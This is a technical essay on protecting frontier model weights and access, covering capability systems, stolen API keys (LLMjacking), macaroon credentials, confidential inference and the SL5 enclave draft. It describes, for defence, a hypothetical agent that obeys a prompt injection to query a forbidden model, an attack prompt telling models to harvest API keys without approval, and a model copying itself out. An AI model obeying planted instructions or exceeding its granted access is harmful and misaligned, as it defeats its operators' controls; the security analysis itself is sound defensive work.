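The engineer first takes the build service's "take" permission over the serving program, then uses it to take the serving program's permission to read the weights. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) describes algorithms that find such routes in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though users can create any number of new programs.

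Snyder also showed how to calculate the minimum number of people or programs that must take part. In the example that number is one, because the engineer alone carries out both steps. A developer that relies on two-party authorization wants it to be at least two for every route to the weights.

Permissions can sometimes pass against the direction of an arrow. For example, a backup program might be able to read the weights and have "take" over an engineer's laptop, which it needs to make backups. The laptop has no permission over the backup program, but an attacker who controls both can still give the laptop access to the weights. The laptop creates an empty folder, and the backup program takes from the laptop the permission to grant things to that folder. The backup program then grants the folder its own permission to read the weights, and the laptop takes that permission from the folder.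 When reviewing a graph like this, the developer should treat a "take" or "grant" arrow between two programs as two-way if the same attacker could control both.

Information can also move without any change in permissions, and *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Bishop, 1988) gives rules for this too. If the serving program can read the weights and write to a results folder, anyone who can read the folder could receive the weights. Bishop assumes that whatever information can move has moved. This is sensible for a program that an attacker controls, but it implies treating everyone who gets answers from a model as if they had its weights.

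To get a more useful answer, the developer has to look at what the programs do. Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permissions from its authority, which includes everything it can bring about through other programs. A researcher who can only send prompts has no permission to read the weights, and lacks the authority to get them only because the prompt service's code never returns them. Because reading code is slow, the developer can use the graph for all the programs an attacker might control and read the code of only the few programs that have to enforce a limit.

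The take-grant model needs some adjustment before it fits real systems. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, concludes that the model can be used to find security flaws in existing computer systems with the right extensions. A developer would also have to extend it to represent permissions that expire or need a second person's approval.

### Revocation, confinement and audit

Critics of capabilities have long argued that nobody can revoke them, that programs can pass them to anyone, and that nobody can find out who has them. The first two criticisms are wrong about most capability operating systems but right about many credentials in use today.

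Revocation works through a forwarder, like the program that counted the researcher's 500 prompts. In Miller and Shapiro's version, the forwarder and its off switch are separate objects that share one stored reference to the resource. A customer with a month's access to a model receives only the forwarder, and when the month ends, the developer uses the switch to erase the stored reference.

The customer still holds a capability for the forwarder, but the forwarder no longer passes requests on. Miller and colleagues concede that the critics are right in one sense, since nobody has revoked the capability itself. The difference is unlikely to matter to the customer, who has lost access either way.

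The forwarder adds a step to every request, though KeyKOS and EROS reduced this overhead by caching each forwarder's target. It also fails if the model service gives the customer a direct reference to itself. The developer should therefore check that the service never returns an address or session key that works without the forwarder. Giving each customer a separate forwarder lets the developer cut off one customer without affecting the others.

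Confinement means running a program so that it can't leak what it learns. In 1984, Boebert argued that a system relying only on capabilities couldn't enforce a standard military rule, under which people with a low clearance can't read secrets and people with a high clearance can't write them where others could read them. Miller and colleagues explain his argument with two users, Alice and Bob. Alice has a low clearance and can read and write a public file. Bob has a high clearance and can read the public file and a secret one, but can't write to the public file.

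Alice stores her write capability for the public file in the file itself. Bob reads the file, finds the capability and uses it to copy the secrets into the public file, where Alice can read them.

Miller and colleagues agree that the attack works in the system Boebert described, where a program can put a capability anywhere it can put data. KeyKOS, EROS and most other capability systems keep the two apart. Bob's permission to read data from the public file doesn't let him take capabilities out of it, so the attack fails at the second step. Miller and colleagues cite a formal proof, from Shapiro and Weber's 2000 paper on EROS, that any capability system with separate controls on data and capabilities can enforce both confinement and Boebert's rule. According to Miller and Shapiro, Boebert later described his paper as "no more than an offhand remark".

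KeyKOS used this separation to run untrusted programs. Miller and Shapiro compare the method to buying a pocket calculator in the days before wireless. The buyer may doubt its arithmetic but can see that no wires connect it to the manufacturer. A developer could run a contractor's test script the same way, by starting a fresh copy with only two capabilities, one for the prompt service and one for a results folder. This doesn't work for a service the contractor is already running, because the developer can't tell what that service is connected to. It also doesn't prevent leaks through timing, which Miller and Shapiro leave out of their analysis.

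The third criticism is harder to answer. Karger and Herbert wrote in 1984 that a security officer investigating an incident has to know who had access to the compromised resource, and they proposed a system that would list those people. Miller and Shapiro reply that the list would leave out anyone who followed good security practice by using a forwarder, because only the forwarder has direct access.

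This is a good argument against relying on such lists, and it applies to ordinary access lists too, since they leave out the engineers who can change the serving program. But the security officer still needs an answer, which the developer can provide by having each forwarder record whom it was made for and every request it receives. If the customer has passed on the capability, the record will show that someone used it, though not necessarily who.

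The security researcher Peter Gutmann did not find these replies convincing. He complained in 2015 that Miller and colleagues could "demolish" almost any myth by picking their examples carefully and proposing solutions that don't have to work in practice. KeyKOS and EROS partly answer this complaint, since they were working systems. But they don't show that a company could move its existing software to a capability system, and neither ran anything like a modern AI cluster.

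### What carries over to a GPU cluster

Designers of capability operating systems usually had one computer in mind, with a single kernel that tracked every capability. A cluster that runs a frontier model contains thousands of GPUs and many separate services for storage, scheduling, monitoring and logins, and no kernel tracks capabilities across all of them.

When a program on one machine needs something from another, it usually has to send a credential over the network as ordinary data. Miller and colleagues accept that Boebert's argument is valid for any system that can't tell data and capabilities apart. The leak he describes can then happen by accident. If a serving program mistakenly writes a storage key to its log, anyone who can read the log can use the key. Miller and Shapiro's programming language can pass capabilities between machines using cryptography, but they acknowledge that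 the protection is somewhat weaker than on a single machine. Credentials that expire quickly and permit very little would limit the damage from a leak.

People are harder to confine than programs, because an engineer who can see a key can pass it on. It is safer to have a launcher hold the key, hidden from the engineer, and start the engineer's jobs with the access those jobs need, just as the Unix shell opens files for a program.

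GPUs are another problem because they normally load the weights through direct memory access, which the seL4 team had to switch off for its information-flow proof. On Linux, part of the software that controls a GPU also runs inside the kernel, so a flaw in it could let an attacker bypass the restrictions on every program on the machine. A developer could use seL4 to separate a small program that holds the decryption keys from a copy of Linux that runs the GPU. That might protect the keys, but Linux would still have the unencrypted weights, and their protection would depend on how well the hardware isolates the GPU.

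For these reasons, a developer can't claim seL4's guarantees for a cluster just because some of its machines run seL4. But much of the research still applies. The take-grant tests work on a graph of services as well as on a graph of programs, and forwarders can control access to a model on any operating system. Most importantly, services can require a narrow credential with each request, so that an attacker can't use the services' permissions the way one used a firewall's in the 2019 Capital One breach.

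Access lists are still useful alongside these credentials because they give the developer one place to see which services can open the weights and to refuse access to everyone else. But Hardy's warning about mixed systems applies if the conversion service accepts a capability for each checkpoint and also keeps its old permission to read them all. The developer has then made the service more complicated without making it safer. The developer can check for this by asking the service to convert a restricted checkpoint without sending a capability for it. If the conversion succeeds, the service still has the old permission.

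## Issuing narrow credentials for queries

A program that queries a commercial model usually has to send an API key, a long random string, with every request. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests a service accepts from other programs.) Keys for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which offers OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, have 52 random letters and digits, too many to guess. But the key is a bearer credential, so a thief with a copy can do whatever the customer can for as long as the key works.

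### Stolen keys

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' keys to generate images that its rules prohibit. Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) describes two programs that the defendants allegedly built around keys stolen from several companies. One gave users a page where they could enter prompts without writing any code. The other was a proxy server that passed the prompts to Microsoft and the images back to the users.

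Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and describes a network in which some people wrote the tools, others sold access and others bought it. These are Microsoft's allegations in a lawsuit. Microsoft blamed credentials that customers had exposed in public, but told the court that it didn't know exactly how the defendants had obtained all of the keys. Programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, as Microsoft researchers did with a storage token.

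A stolen key may come with privileges that the thief could not have obtained by applying. Microsoft lets some approved customers change the content filters or switch off abuse monitoring, and a thief with one of their keys would presumably get the same treatment. If a developer offers a restricted model to 50 approved companies, a thief with a key from any one of them can use the model without being approved.

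By 2026 the practice was known as LLMjacking, and access was being sold at retail. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) put the cost to victims at hundreds of thousands of dollars. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that some victims ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day, and that victims included banks, retailers and transport companies. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes Jet Night, a service that sells unlimited use for about $60 a month and that Google believes runs on stolen keys. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026) reports half a million requests in eight hours, or about 17 a second.

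Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that many providers set no limit on how much an account can use and bill only at the end of a cycle, so a victim may not notice a stolen key for weeks. They also found a grey market of resellers, which they attribute to high prices and to rules about which countries can use a model. Smith says in *AI Token Jacking* that stolen keys can reach these resellers within minutes.

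Besides saving money, using someone else's key keeps attackers anonymous and protects them from account bans, Markovic (2026) notes in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. A decoy AI server run by the security company Symantec received more than 127,000 outside requests, many of them attempts to use stolen keys or find models that anyone could reach.

Other decoys have received similar amounts of traffic. SecurityWeek reports that the security company GreyNoise counted 80,469 sessions in 11 days from a campaign that probed more than 70 model endpoints. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a separate operation that found exposed systems, tested them and sold access. These counts don't measure the chance that a particular key will be stolen, because decoys record attempts, and one automated scanner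 can make thousands. GreyNoise also thought that security researchers or bug hunters were behind another campaign it recorded.

Most of the evidence also concerns financial losses. A spending cap protects a customer from a million-dollar bill, but the harm from a restricted model may come from a few hundred answers that cost almost nothing. The developer therefore has to limit what each credential permits as well as its spending.

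### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) introduces a credential that its holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. The name plays on cookies, the small strings that websites use to recognise logged-in users.

Macaroons rely on HMAC, a standard function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short tag. Only someone with the key can compute the correct tag for a message, and nobody can recover the key from a tag.

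To make a macaroon, the service chooses a secret root key K and an identifier, and computes the first tag from them. To add a restriction, the service or any later holder computes a new tag, using the previous tag as the key and the text of the restriction as the message:

t₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

t₁ = HMAC(t₀, restriction 1)

t₂ = HMAC(t₁, restriction 2)

The finished macaroon contains the identifier, both restrictions and t₂, but not t₀ or t₁. When it arrives with a request, the server looks up K, repeats the three calculations and compares its result with the t₂ it received. If the two match, nobody has altered the text, and the server then checks whether the request satisfies both restrictions.

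Someone who receives this macaroon can add a third restriction, because that requires only t₂. They can't remove restriction 2 by deleting its text, because the server would then calculate t₁ as the final tag, which the recipient doesn't have and can't calculate from t₂. The person who added restriction 2 still has t₁, so they can still use the macaroon without that restriction.

Macaroons allow attenuation over a network without a kernel to enforce it. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) analyses the construction formally. But a macaroon is ordinary data, so anyone who copies it can use it within its restrictions.

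### Conditions that another service confirms

Some conditions are hard for the developer's server to check. For example, an outside testing organisation may want its macaroon to work only while a particular employee is logged in to the organisation's own systems, which the developer can't access. The organisation can add a third-party restriction, which makes the macaroon valid only when it comes with proof from the organisation's login service that the employee is logged in.

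The organisation first creates a fresh key, C, and puts two encrypted copies of it into the restriction. It encrypts one copy, together with the condition that the employee is logged in, so that only the login service can open it. It encrypts the other with the macaroon's current tag, and the developer's server can open that copy because it can recalculate every tag from K.

Before querying the model, the employee's software sends the login service its copy of C. If the employee is logged in, the service returns a second macaroon, called a discharge, with C as its root key. The service can add restrictions, such as expiry after five minutes. The developer's server then receives both macaroons, decrypts C and uses it to check the discharge, so the developer and the login service never have to communicate.

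The employee's software also has to tie the discharge to the main macaroon, for example by hashing their tags together. Otherwise, a fake website that tricked the software into sending it a discharge might be able to use that discharge elsewhere. López-Alt's proofs showed that the encryption has to detect tampering as well as hide C.

The same mechanism can enforce two-party authorization. A developer could require a discharge from an approval service that issues one only after a second person agrees to the test.

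### Public keys, token exchange and sender binding

Only a server that knows K can check a macaroon, and any server that knows K can also create new ones with no restrictions. A developer that sells access through a cloud partner must therefore either trust the partner with K or have the partner check every request with the developer.

With public-key signatures, a service can check a credential without holding a key that could create one. In Biscuit, an open-source design, the issuer signs the first block of restrictions and includes a new private key for signing the next. A holder who adds a block signs it with that key, replaces the key with a new one, and passes on the result. In UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Network), a credential is a chain of signed delegations. Each delegation names the recipient's public key, and only someone with the matching private key can use the permission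 or delegate it further.

Speed was one of the main arguments for macaroons. On a server of the time, Birgisson and colleagues measured 2.8 microseconds for an HMAC and 458 microseconds for a signature with RSA, a common public-key method. That difference is large for a service that delivers small images, but it matters much less for a language model, which may take several seconds to answer. A developer can therefore choose between HMACs and signatures according to who needs to check the credentials.

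OAuth, the standard behind most "log in with" buttons, is more centralised. Its credentials are called access tokens, which are unrelated to the tokens that models process. Under an extension called token exchange, a program sends its access token to an authorization server and requests a narrower one. The server can refuse, and it has a record of every access token it issues. But each narrowing takes another request, and nobody can get a new access token while the server is down.

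| Credential | Who can narrow it | Who can check it | Can a thief use a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API key | Only the service | The service | Yes |
| Macaroon | Any holder | Servers with the root key | Yes, within its restrictions |
| Biscuit | Any holder | Anyone with the public key | Yes, within its restrictions |
| UCAN | The recipient it names | Anyone with the public keys | Not without the private key |
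| OAuth access token | The authorization server | Depends on the format | Yes, unless bound to its sender |

These designs can be combined. Slides by Madden (2024), an application security specialist, describe OAuth access tokens that are also macaroons, so a holder can shorten the expiry time or reduce the scope without contacting the server. Madden also gives reasons for avoiding macaroons, including the lack of a formal standard and the quirks of the most common software library. For a developer that already uses OAuth, token exchange will probably be easier to maintain.

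Binding an access token to its sender makes a copy much less useful. The customer's program generates a private key, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the matching public key into the token. The program then signs each request with the private key. Someone who finds the token in a log can't use it because they can't sign new requests. Macaroons can do this too, with a restriction that requires a signature from a particular key.

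This doesn't help if the attacker controls the customer's machine. Keeping the private key in a security chip stops the attacker from copying it, but they can still use the chip to sign requests until someone removes the attacker from the machine.

A developer can go further and bind access to a particular program. Some processors provide attestation, which is signed evidence of what code and configuration they are running. The authorization server can check this evidence and issue an access token only to the approved version of a test program, whose private key stays inside the protected part of the machine. If an attacker changes the program, the evidence changes and the server won't issue a token. But attestation doesn't show that the approved program is safe. If the program accepts prompts from anyone on the network, they can all use its access to query the model.

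### An evaluator's credential

Suppose a testing organisation has agreed to measure how well a restricted model, R2, answers dangerous chemistry questions. The developer gives it a macaroon that permits queries to R2 for one project, up to 200,000 tokens a day, for eight hours. The organisation adds its login condition and passes the macaroon to an evaluator. At 10:30 the evaluator starts an AI agent to run some of the tests, and adds two more restrictions before handing over a copy:

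| Added by | Content | New tag |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Identifier: eval-4821 | t₀ = HMAC(K, identifier) |
| Developer | Model is R2 | t₁ = HMAC(t₀, restriction) |
| Developer | Project is chem-eval | t₂ = HMAC(t₁, restriction) |
| Developer | Project uses at most 200,000 tokens a day | t₃ = HMAC(t₂, restriction) |
| Developer | Before 17:00 on March 9 | t₄ = HMAC(t₃, restriction) |
| Organisation | Evaluator is logged in | t₅ = HMAC(t₄, restriction) |
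| Evaluator | Counter agent-7 is at most 20,000 tokens | t₆ = HMAC(t₅, restriction) |
| Evaluator | Before 11:30 on March 9 | t₇ = HMAC(t₆, restriction) |

The agent receives only t₇. It can't use the evaluator's remaining allowance or work past 11:30. It also needs a new discharge every five minutes, which the evaluator's software fetches from the login service. If the evaluator logs out, the agent loses access within five minutes.

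Quotas take more care than the other restrictions because a macaroon can state a limit, but the server has to count the tokens used. The server should keep one daily count for the whole project, or the evaluator could get another 200,000 tokens by asking for a new macaroon. The agent needs its own counter, because it would otherwise lose its 20,000-token allowance once the project's total passed that number. Its use counts toward both limits, so multiple agents together still can't exceed the project's 200,000.

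At 11:10 the agent opens a document that contains a hidden instruction to send its questions to R3, a more powerful restricted model. This is called prompt injection, and it can turn an agent into a confused deputy. The agent follows the instruction and asks R3 for an answer of up to 2,000 tokens:

| Server's check | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a root key for eval-4821? | Yes | Pass |
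| Does the final tag match? | Yes, t₇ | Pass |
| Is the login discharge valid? | Yes, until 11:13 | Pass |
| Is it before 11:30 and 17:00? | Yes, 11:10 | Pass |
| Is the project chem-eval? | Yes | Pass |
| Is the model R2? | No, R3 | **Refuse** |

The agent can't get around this by editing the macaroon. If it deletes the line about R2, the final tag no longer matches. If it adds a line permitting R3, the request would have to be for both models at once, which is impossible.

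If the agent had asked for R2, the server would have made one more check by reserving 2,000 tokens from both counters before starting the model, then returned whatever the answer didn't use. If the server counted tokens only after the answer was finished, the agent could exceed its limit with one long answer. And if ten serving machines kept separate counts, the agent could use its last 2,000 tokens ten times by querying all ten machines at once.

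The macaroon would not have stopped an instruction to ask R2 something dangerous, because the evaluator's job is to ask R2 dangerous questions and nothing in the macaroon can distinguish a planted question from one in the test.

### Credentials for AI agents

An agent that runs under the evaluator's account has the evaluator's ambient authority, so it can read every key stored in the evaluator's files. Attackers know that agents can read such keys. The operators of one attack tool mistook Symantec's decoy for an unprotected model and sent it their entire prompt. According to Markovic, they instructed the model to treat reading API keys and configuration files as ordinary development work, and to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval.

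An agent, like an engineer, doesn't need to see its credential. A small program outside the agent's isolated environment can hold the macaroon and attach it to each request. An attacker who hides instructions in a document then can't make the agent reveal the macaroon, but can still trick it into sending requests.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending OAuth and a related login standard with credentials that identify the agent, the user and what the user has delegated. A service could then trace a suspicious query to an agent and from there to a person. Token exchange already has a field for recording who is acting on whose behalf. The paper also suggests translating a user's plain-language instructions into formal permissions. That would be convenient, but a translation mistake could grant permissions the user didn't intend, so the user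 should read the result before approving it.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) addresses the problem inside the agent with a system called CaMeL. A model turns the user's request into a short program before it sees any untrusted documents, so text in a document can't add a step to the program. A separate interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test of agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

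In the chemistry example, CaMeL could have prevented the request to R3 from being sent, whereas the macaroon only ensured that it failed. The developer can't rely on every customer to run a system like CaMeL, so it still needs the server's check.

### How long a stolen credential works

If a thief steals a credential at a random moment in its life, half of its life remains on average. That leaves 45 days for a 90-day key, which is 8,640 times as long as the seven and a half minutes left for a 15-minute access token.

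Even in seven and a half minutes, a thief could send about 7,800 requests at the rate Antipov reports, so the quota in the evaluator's macaroon matters as much as the expiry time. A quota of 20,000 tokens would limit the thief to ten answers of 2,000 tokens each, however fast the requests arrived.

Stolen credentials are often found in old logs or published code, and by then a 15-minute access token has almost certainly expired. The average therefore probably overstates the exposure from short-lived tokens in these cases. It understates the exposure when an attacker stays on the customer's machine and steals every new access token as it arrives, because the theft continues until someone discovers the break-in.

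The customer's program also has to obtain a new access token every 15 minutes. In OAuth, it often does this with a refresh token, which may last for months. If the customer stores both tokens in the same file, a thief will take both, and the access token's short lifetime will achieve very little. The refresh token should be bound to a key in hardware, or the program should have to present fresh attestation each time it renews the access token.

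### Limiting what the model can compute

Every credential described so far controls whether a request reaches the model. A request that gets through can use the whole model. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying least privilege inside the model, so that a request can use only some of the model's internal computations.

A language model does much of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by large grids of weights. Rauba and colleagues replace a grid W with a sum of simpler pieces, each made from one column of a tall grid B and one row of a wide grid A. The developer chooses a setting g for each request, and the model uses only the first g pieces:

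W(g) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_gA_g

A higher setting includes everything in the lower ones, so raising g can only add to what the model can compute. Cutting pieces from an ordinary model tends to damage it unpredictably, so Rauba and colleagues trained the pieces further, optimising the model at every step both at full strength and at one randomly chosen lower setting. The developer can change g between requests without storing a second copy of the model.

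They tested this on Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, using puzzles such as checking whether brackets match. Accuracy fell as they lowered g, most of all on the hardest puzzles. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, about half that size, they lowered g in selected parts of the model and found combinations that reduced its scores on chemistry, or on chemistry and biology, while largely preserving other subjects. They also report that the suppressed information became much harder to recover from the model's internal activity, which suggests that the model was doing more than declining to answer.

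The evaluator's macaroon could include the setting as one more line. A customer who needs help with accounting might get a version of the model that is bad at chemistry, while the evaluator gets the model's full capabilities.

The evidence that selective suppression is feasible is still thin. Rauba and colleagues call their evidence overwhelming, but they tested exam questions and puzzles on models far smaller than any restricted frontier model. They acknowledge that people may be able to recover suppressed abilities with clever prompts or further training. It may also be harder to separate dangerous chemistry from useful chemistry than to separate chemistry from history.

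One of their methods for choosing g would be risky as a security control. It starts with a low g and raises it when the model is uncertain, which saves computation on easy requests. But a request for help with a weapon may well be difficult, and the resulting uncertainty would raise g and let the model use more of its abilities. The credential would have to cap g regardless of the model's uncertainty.

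### Missing checks, slow revocation and sharing

A restriction has no effect unless the server enforces it. If a server runs old software that doesn't recognise "Counter agent-7", it has to refuse the request. If a programmer makes it skip unfamiliar lines instead, perhaps to avoid breaking customers' programs during an upgrade, the server won't enforce the agent's limit.

New features create a similar gap. Birgisson and colleagues give the example of a read-only storage service that later adds a delete command. Macaroons issued before the change don't restrict deleting, because the service had no delete command then. The evaluator's macaroon has the same weakness, since it limits the model and the project but not the type of request. If the developer adds a way to train R2 further, the evaluator may be able to use it. To prevent this, the developer could add the line "Request is a prompt"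 to every macaroon, or have the server refuse each new kind of request unless a macaroon explicitly permits it.

Revocation is simple if the server keeps root keys in a database. The developer deletes the key for eval-4821, and the evaluator's and agent's macaroons both stop working. The server can cut off only the agent by setting the limit on counter agent-7 to zero. But some services avoid a database by encrypting the root key and storing it in the macaroon's identifier, which leaves nothing to delete. These services have to keep a list of revoked identifiers or wait for the macaroon to expire.

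Even with a database, revocation isn't complete until the slowest server stops accepting the credential. This takes longer if servers cache the results of earlier checks, a shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. The developer can measure the delay by revoking a test credential during a task and recording when the last answer arrives.

None of these designs prevents a customer from deliberately sharing access. Even if a credential is bound to a private key in a security chip, the customer can set up a proxy that signs other people's prompts with that key. The defendants in Microsoft's case allegedly ran such a proxy with stolen keys, and a paying customer could do the same with its own key. The developer would see every request come from the right machine with the right signature.

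The quota at least limits how much the customer can give away. The developer can also look for signs of sharing, such as queries at all hours or in many languages, and can ban resale in the contract. Those measures depend on knowing who the customer is, which a credential can't establish.

### Replacing the cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5, 2026 that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the algorithms. They said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027, with critical systems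 finishing earlier.

A broken signature scheme would be worse for a developer than a stolen credential. An attacker who could forge the developer's signature could create credentials for any model, with any quota and expiry time. Short lifetimes would not help, because the attacker could create a new credential whenever one expired.

Macaroons with only the developer's own restrictions are probably less exposed than Biscuit, UCAN or signed access tokens, because they depend on HMAC and the post-quantum standards replace public-key methods. But the statement leaves out too much to be sure which systems are affected. Macaroons also usually travel over encrypted connections that use public-key cryptography, and an attacker who could read those connections could copy the macaroons.

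The developer therefore needs to be able to replace a signature scheme quickly. Each credential should identify the key that signed it, and the server should keep its own list of which algorithm goes with each key. If the server accepts whatever algorithm the credential specifies, an attacker can specify the broken one. During the switch, the server accepts both old and new credentials, then removes the old keys from its list. With eight-hour credentials, the overlap can be as short as a working day, but with 90-day credentials, the developer must either wait three months or cut customers off.

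The new signatures are also much larger. Ed25519, a common current scheme, produces 64-byte signatures, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, a post-quantum standard, has 2,420-byte signatures and 1,312-byte public keys. A Biscuit stores a signature and a public key for each block, so three blocks using ML-DSA would take about 11 kilobytes. By default, many web servers reject request headers larger than about 8 kilobytes. A rehearsal would let a developer find this problem before having to replace every credential.

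## Keeping the weights behind a narrow interface

The program that answers a customer's prompts has to read the weights, no matter how little the customer's credential permits. The developer can still make it very hard for anyone who maintains or attacks that program to copy them. The developer stores the weights only in encrypted form and releases the key only to machines verified to be running approved code. Nobody who works on those machines gets an interactive shell (a command line that accepts any instruction). The machines' services answer prompts or carry out approved training steps, and they have no command that returns weights.

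### Releasing the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out this design for inference. The weights can't stay encrypted while the model runs, because methods for computing on encrypted data aren't yet practical for large models. The inference program therefore runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine whose memory the hardware closes to all other software, including debuggers and the operating system's kernel. It gets the key like this:

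1. The host machine starts the program in the trusted environment, and the hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and of the software beneath it.
2. The program creates a new public key and a matching private key.
3. The hardware signs an attestation document that contains the fingerprints and the public key.
4. The program sends the document to a key service, along with an encrypted copy of the data key that opens the weights.
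5. The key service checks the signature and looks for the fingerprints on its list of approved code. If it finds them, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the program's public key and sends it back.
6. The program recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

An attacker who controls the host can copy all of these messages, but can't decrypt the reply without the private key, which never leaves the trusted environment. If the attacker modifies the program to save the weights to disk, its fingerprint changes and the key service rejects the request.

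In the earlier example of 70 people with a route to the weights, this design could end the access of the 12 who read them directly. It would not block the 60 engineers who can merge changes into the serving system, because the developer would approve and sign whatever they merged. The machine that compiles the program matters just as much, since malware there could add a leak to code that reviewers had found harmless. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a reproducible build, in which several parties separately compile the same source code and check that they get identical programs. A cloud partner can be one of those parties because the program contains no secrets.

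When the developer retires a version of the program, it should also remove that version's fingerprint from the key service's approved list. Suppose the developer finds a flaw in version 12 and moves to version 13. If version 12 stays on the list, an attacker who controls a host can start it, pass attestation, receive the key and exploit the flaw. The service should also never release a key to a program running in debug mode, because an attacker could inspect the program's memory.

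### Who controls the key service

The key service can run in three places:

| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | It may already support attestation | A cloud administrator can edit its rules |
| A machine the developer owns | A stolen cloud account can't change the rules | The developer has to build it securely and connect it to the cloud |
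| Inside the trusted environment | The key never leaves protected memory | It is hard to build, and the key may not survive a restart |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an attacker could get around the cloud provider's service with one stolen administrator account. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, looks up which key protects them, adds the stolen account to the list of accounts allowed to decrypt, and decrypts the weights without any attestation. A developer that adopts this option has to treat everyone who can edit the key service's rules as someone who can read the weights.

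Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND's security levels 4 and 5 effectively require the third option. But some trusted environments have no permanent storage, so the key might exist only in the memory of a machine that must never be switched off.

For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine has to load the weights. If a developer starts its serving machines during one hour every Monday, the service can stay disconnected for the other 167 hours of the week. However, a machine that crashes on Tuesday stays down until someone reconnects the key service.

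None of this helps if an unencrypted copy exists somewhere else. Training usually finishes outside a trusted environment, which leaves such a copy in the developer's storage. The developer can destroy that copy and any unencrypted backups after encrypting the model, or avoid creating them by doing the final training inside a trusted environment.

A thief can also take the encrypted weights and wait for someone to break the encryption. The exchange in step 5 may be the easiest part to break, because it uses public-key cryptography. Someone who recorded that exchange and later broke its encryption would have the data key. A developer switching to post-quantum standards should probably migrate key release early.

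### The SL5 draft and its weight enclaves

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give the fullest specification of such a system in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's level 5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a powerful state. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but don't necessarily endorse the result.

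The document is version 0.1, from March 2026, and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It is written as a set of additions to the US government's standard catalogue of security controls. A developer that met all its requirements would still lack many ordinary protections that level 5 needs.

Thiergart and colleagues start with a network that has no connection to the outside world. Inside it are weight enclaves, isolated groups of machines that alone may hold the unencrypted weights of the most dangerous models:

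| | Inside a weight enclave | On the rest of the isolated network |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Training, fine-tuning, inference and study of the model's internals | Programming, AI-run experiments, lower-risk models |
| Code that may run | Only code that has passed testing and carries an approved signature | Unreviewed code too, if it runs in a confined environment |
| Interactive coding | Prohibited | Allowed |

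Enclave machines run only software on an approved list. The ban on interactive coding follows from this rule. A shell or programming notebook can run any instruction a person types, so approving one amounts to approving every program anyone might write in it.

The rules for AI-run experiments are designed for a company whose models do much of its research. A restricted model inside the enclave writes the code for an experiment, and the code runs in a confined machine outside, with few privileges and no direct access to the weights. Any harmful code the model wrote, by mistake or because an attacker had manipulated it, would therefore not run next to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also count a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider, but this version has no measures specifically for that threat.

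The arrangement suits experiments on small models better than experiments on the restricted model. If an AI researcher wants to try a new way of fine-tuning the restricted model, its code needs direct access to the weights, so the code has to be tested and signed like anyone else's.

Each enclave has to fit in one building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. A hardware cap limits how much data can leave, and anything larger has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these restrictions might make training one model across several sites infeasible. They suggest carrying updates between sites once a day, but call this speculative.

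Incoming data can be dangerous too, because it could carry prompt injections or training examples that plant a hidden behaviour. The draft requires the developer to hold all outside data in a separate area until it passes screening. But Thiergart and colleagues say the best screening available can't stop a sophisticated attacker, so the enclave has to stay secure even when some malicious data gets through.

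### Protecting weights on the accelerator

The main processor passes the weights to accelerators, the chips that do most of the model's calculations. If the trusted environment covers only the main processor, the weights leave the environment as soon as the model loads.

The safest arrangement releases the data key directly to the accelerator, so the main processor handles only encrypted data. Many systems instead decrypt the weights in a trusted environment on the main processor and encrypt them again for the accelerator, so both must be secure. A developer can also attach an unprotected accelerator to the main processor's trusted environment, but the weights then cross the connection unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this method isn't fully secure.

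For level 5, Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control access to its own memory. It would block the host machine's access before decrypting anything and restore it only after encrypting the results. Accelerators would also verify one another and encrypt everything they exchange.

Hardware on sale in March 2026 fell short of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depended on a trusted environment in the main processor, so a flaw there could expose the weights on the accelerator. Manufacturers also excluded physical attacks from their security guarantees. The guarantees therefore don't cover physical attacks by a data-centre technician, whose status as an insider was disputed between Anthropic and its critic. A developer can't answer the critic by citing these chips' security features alone.

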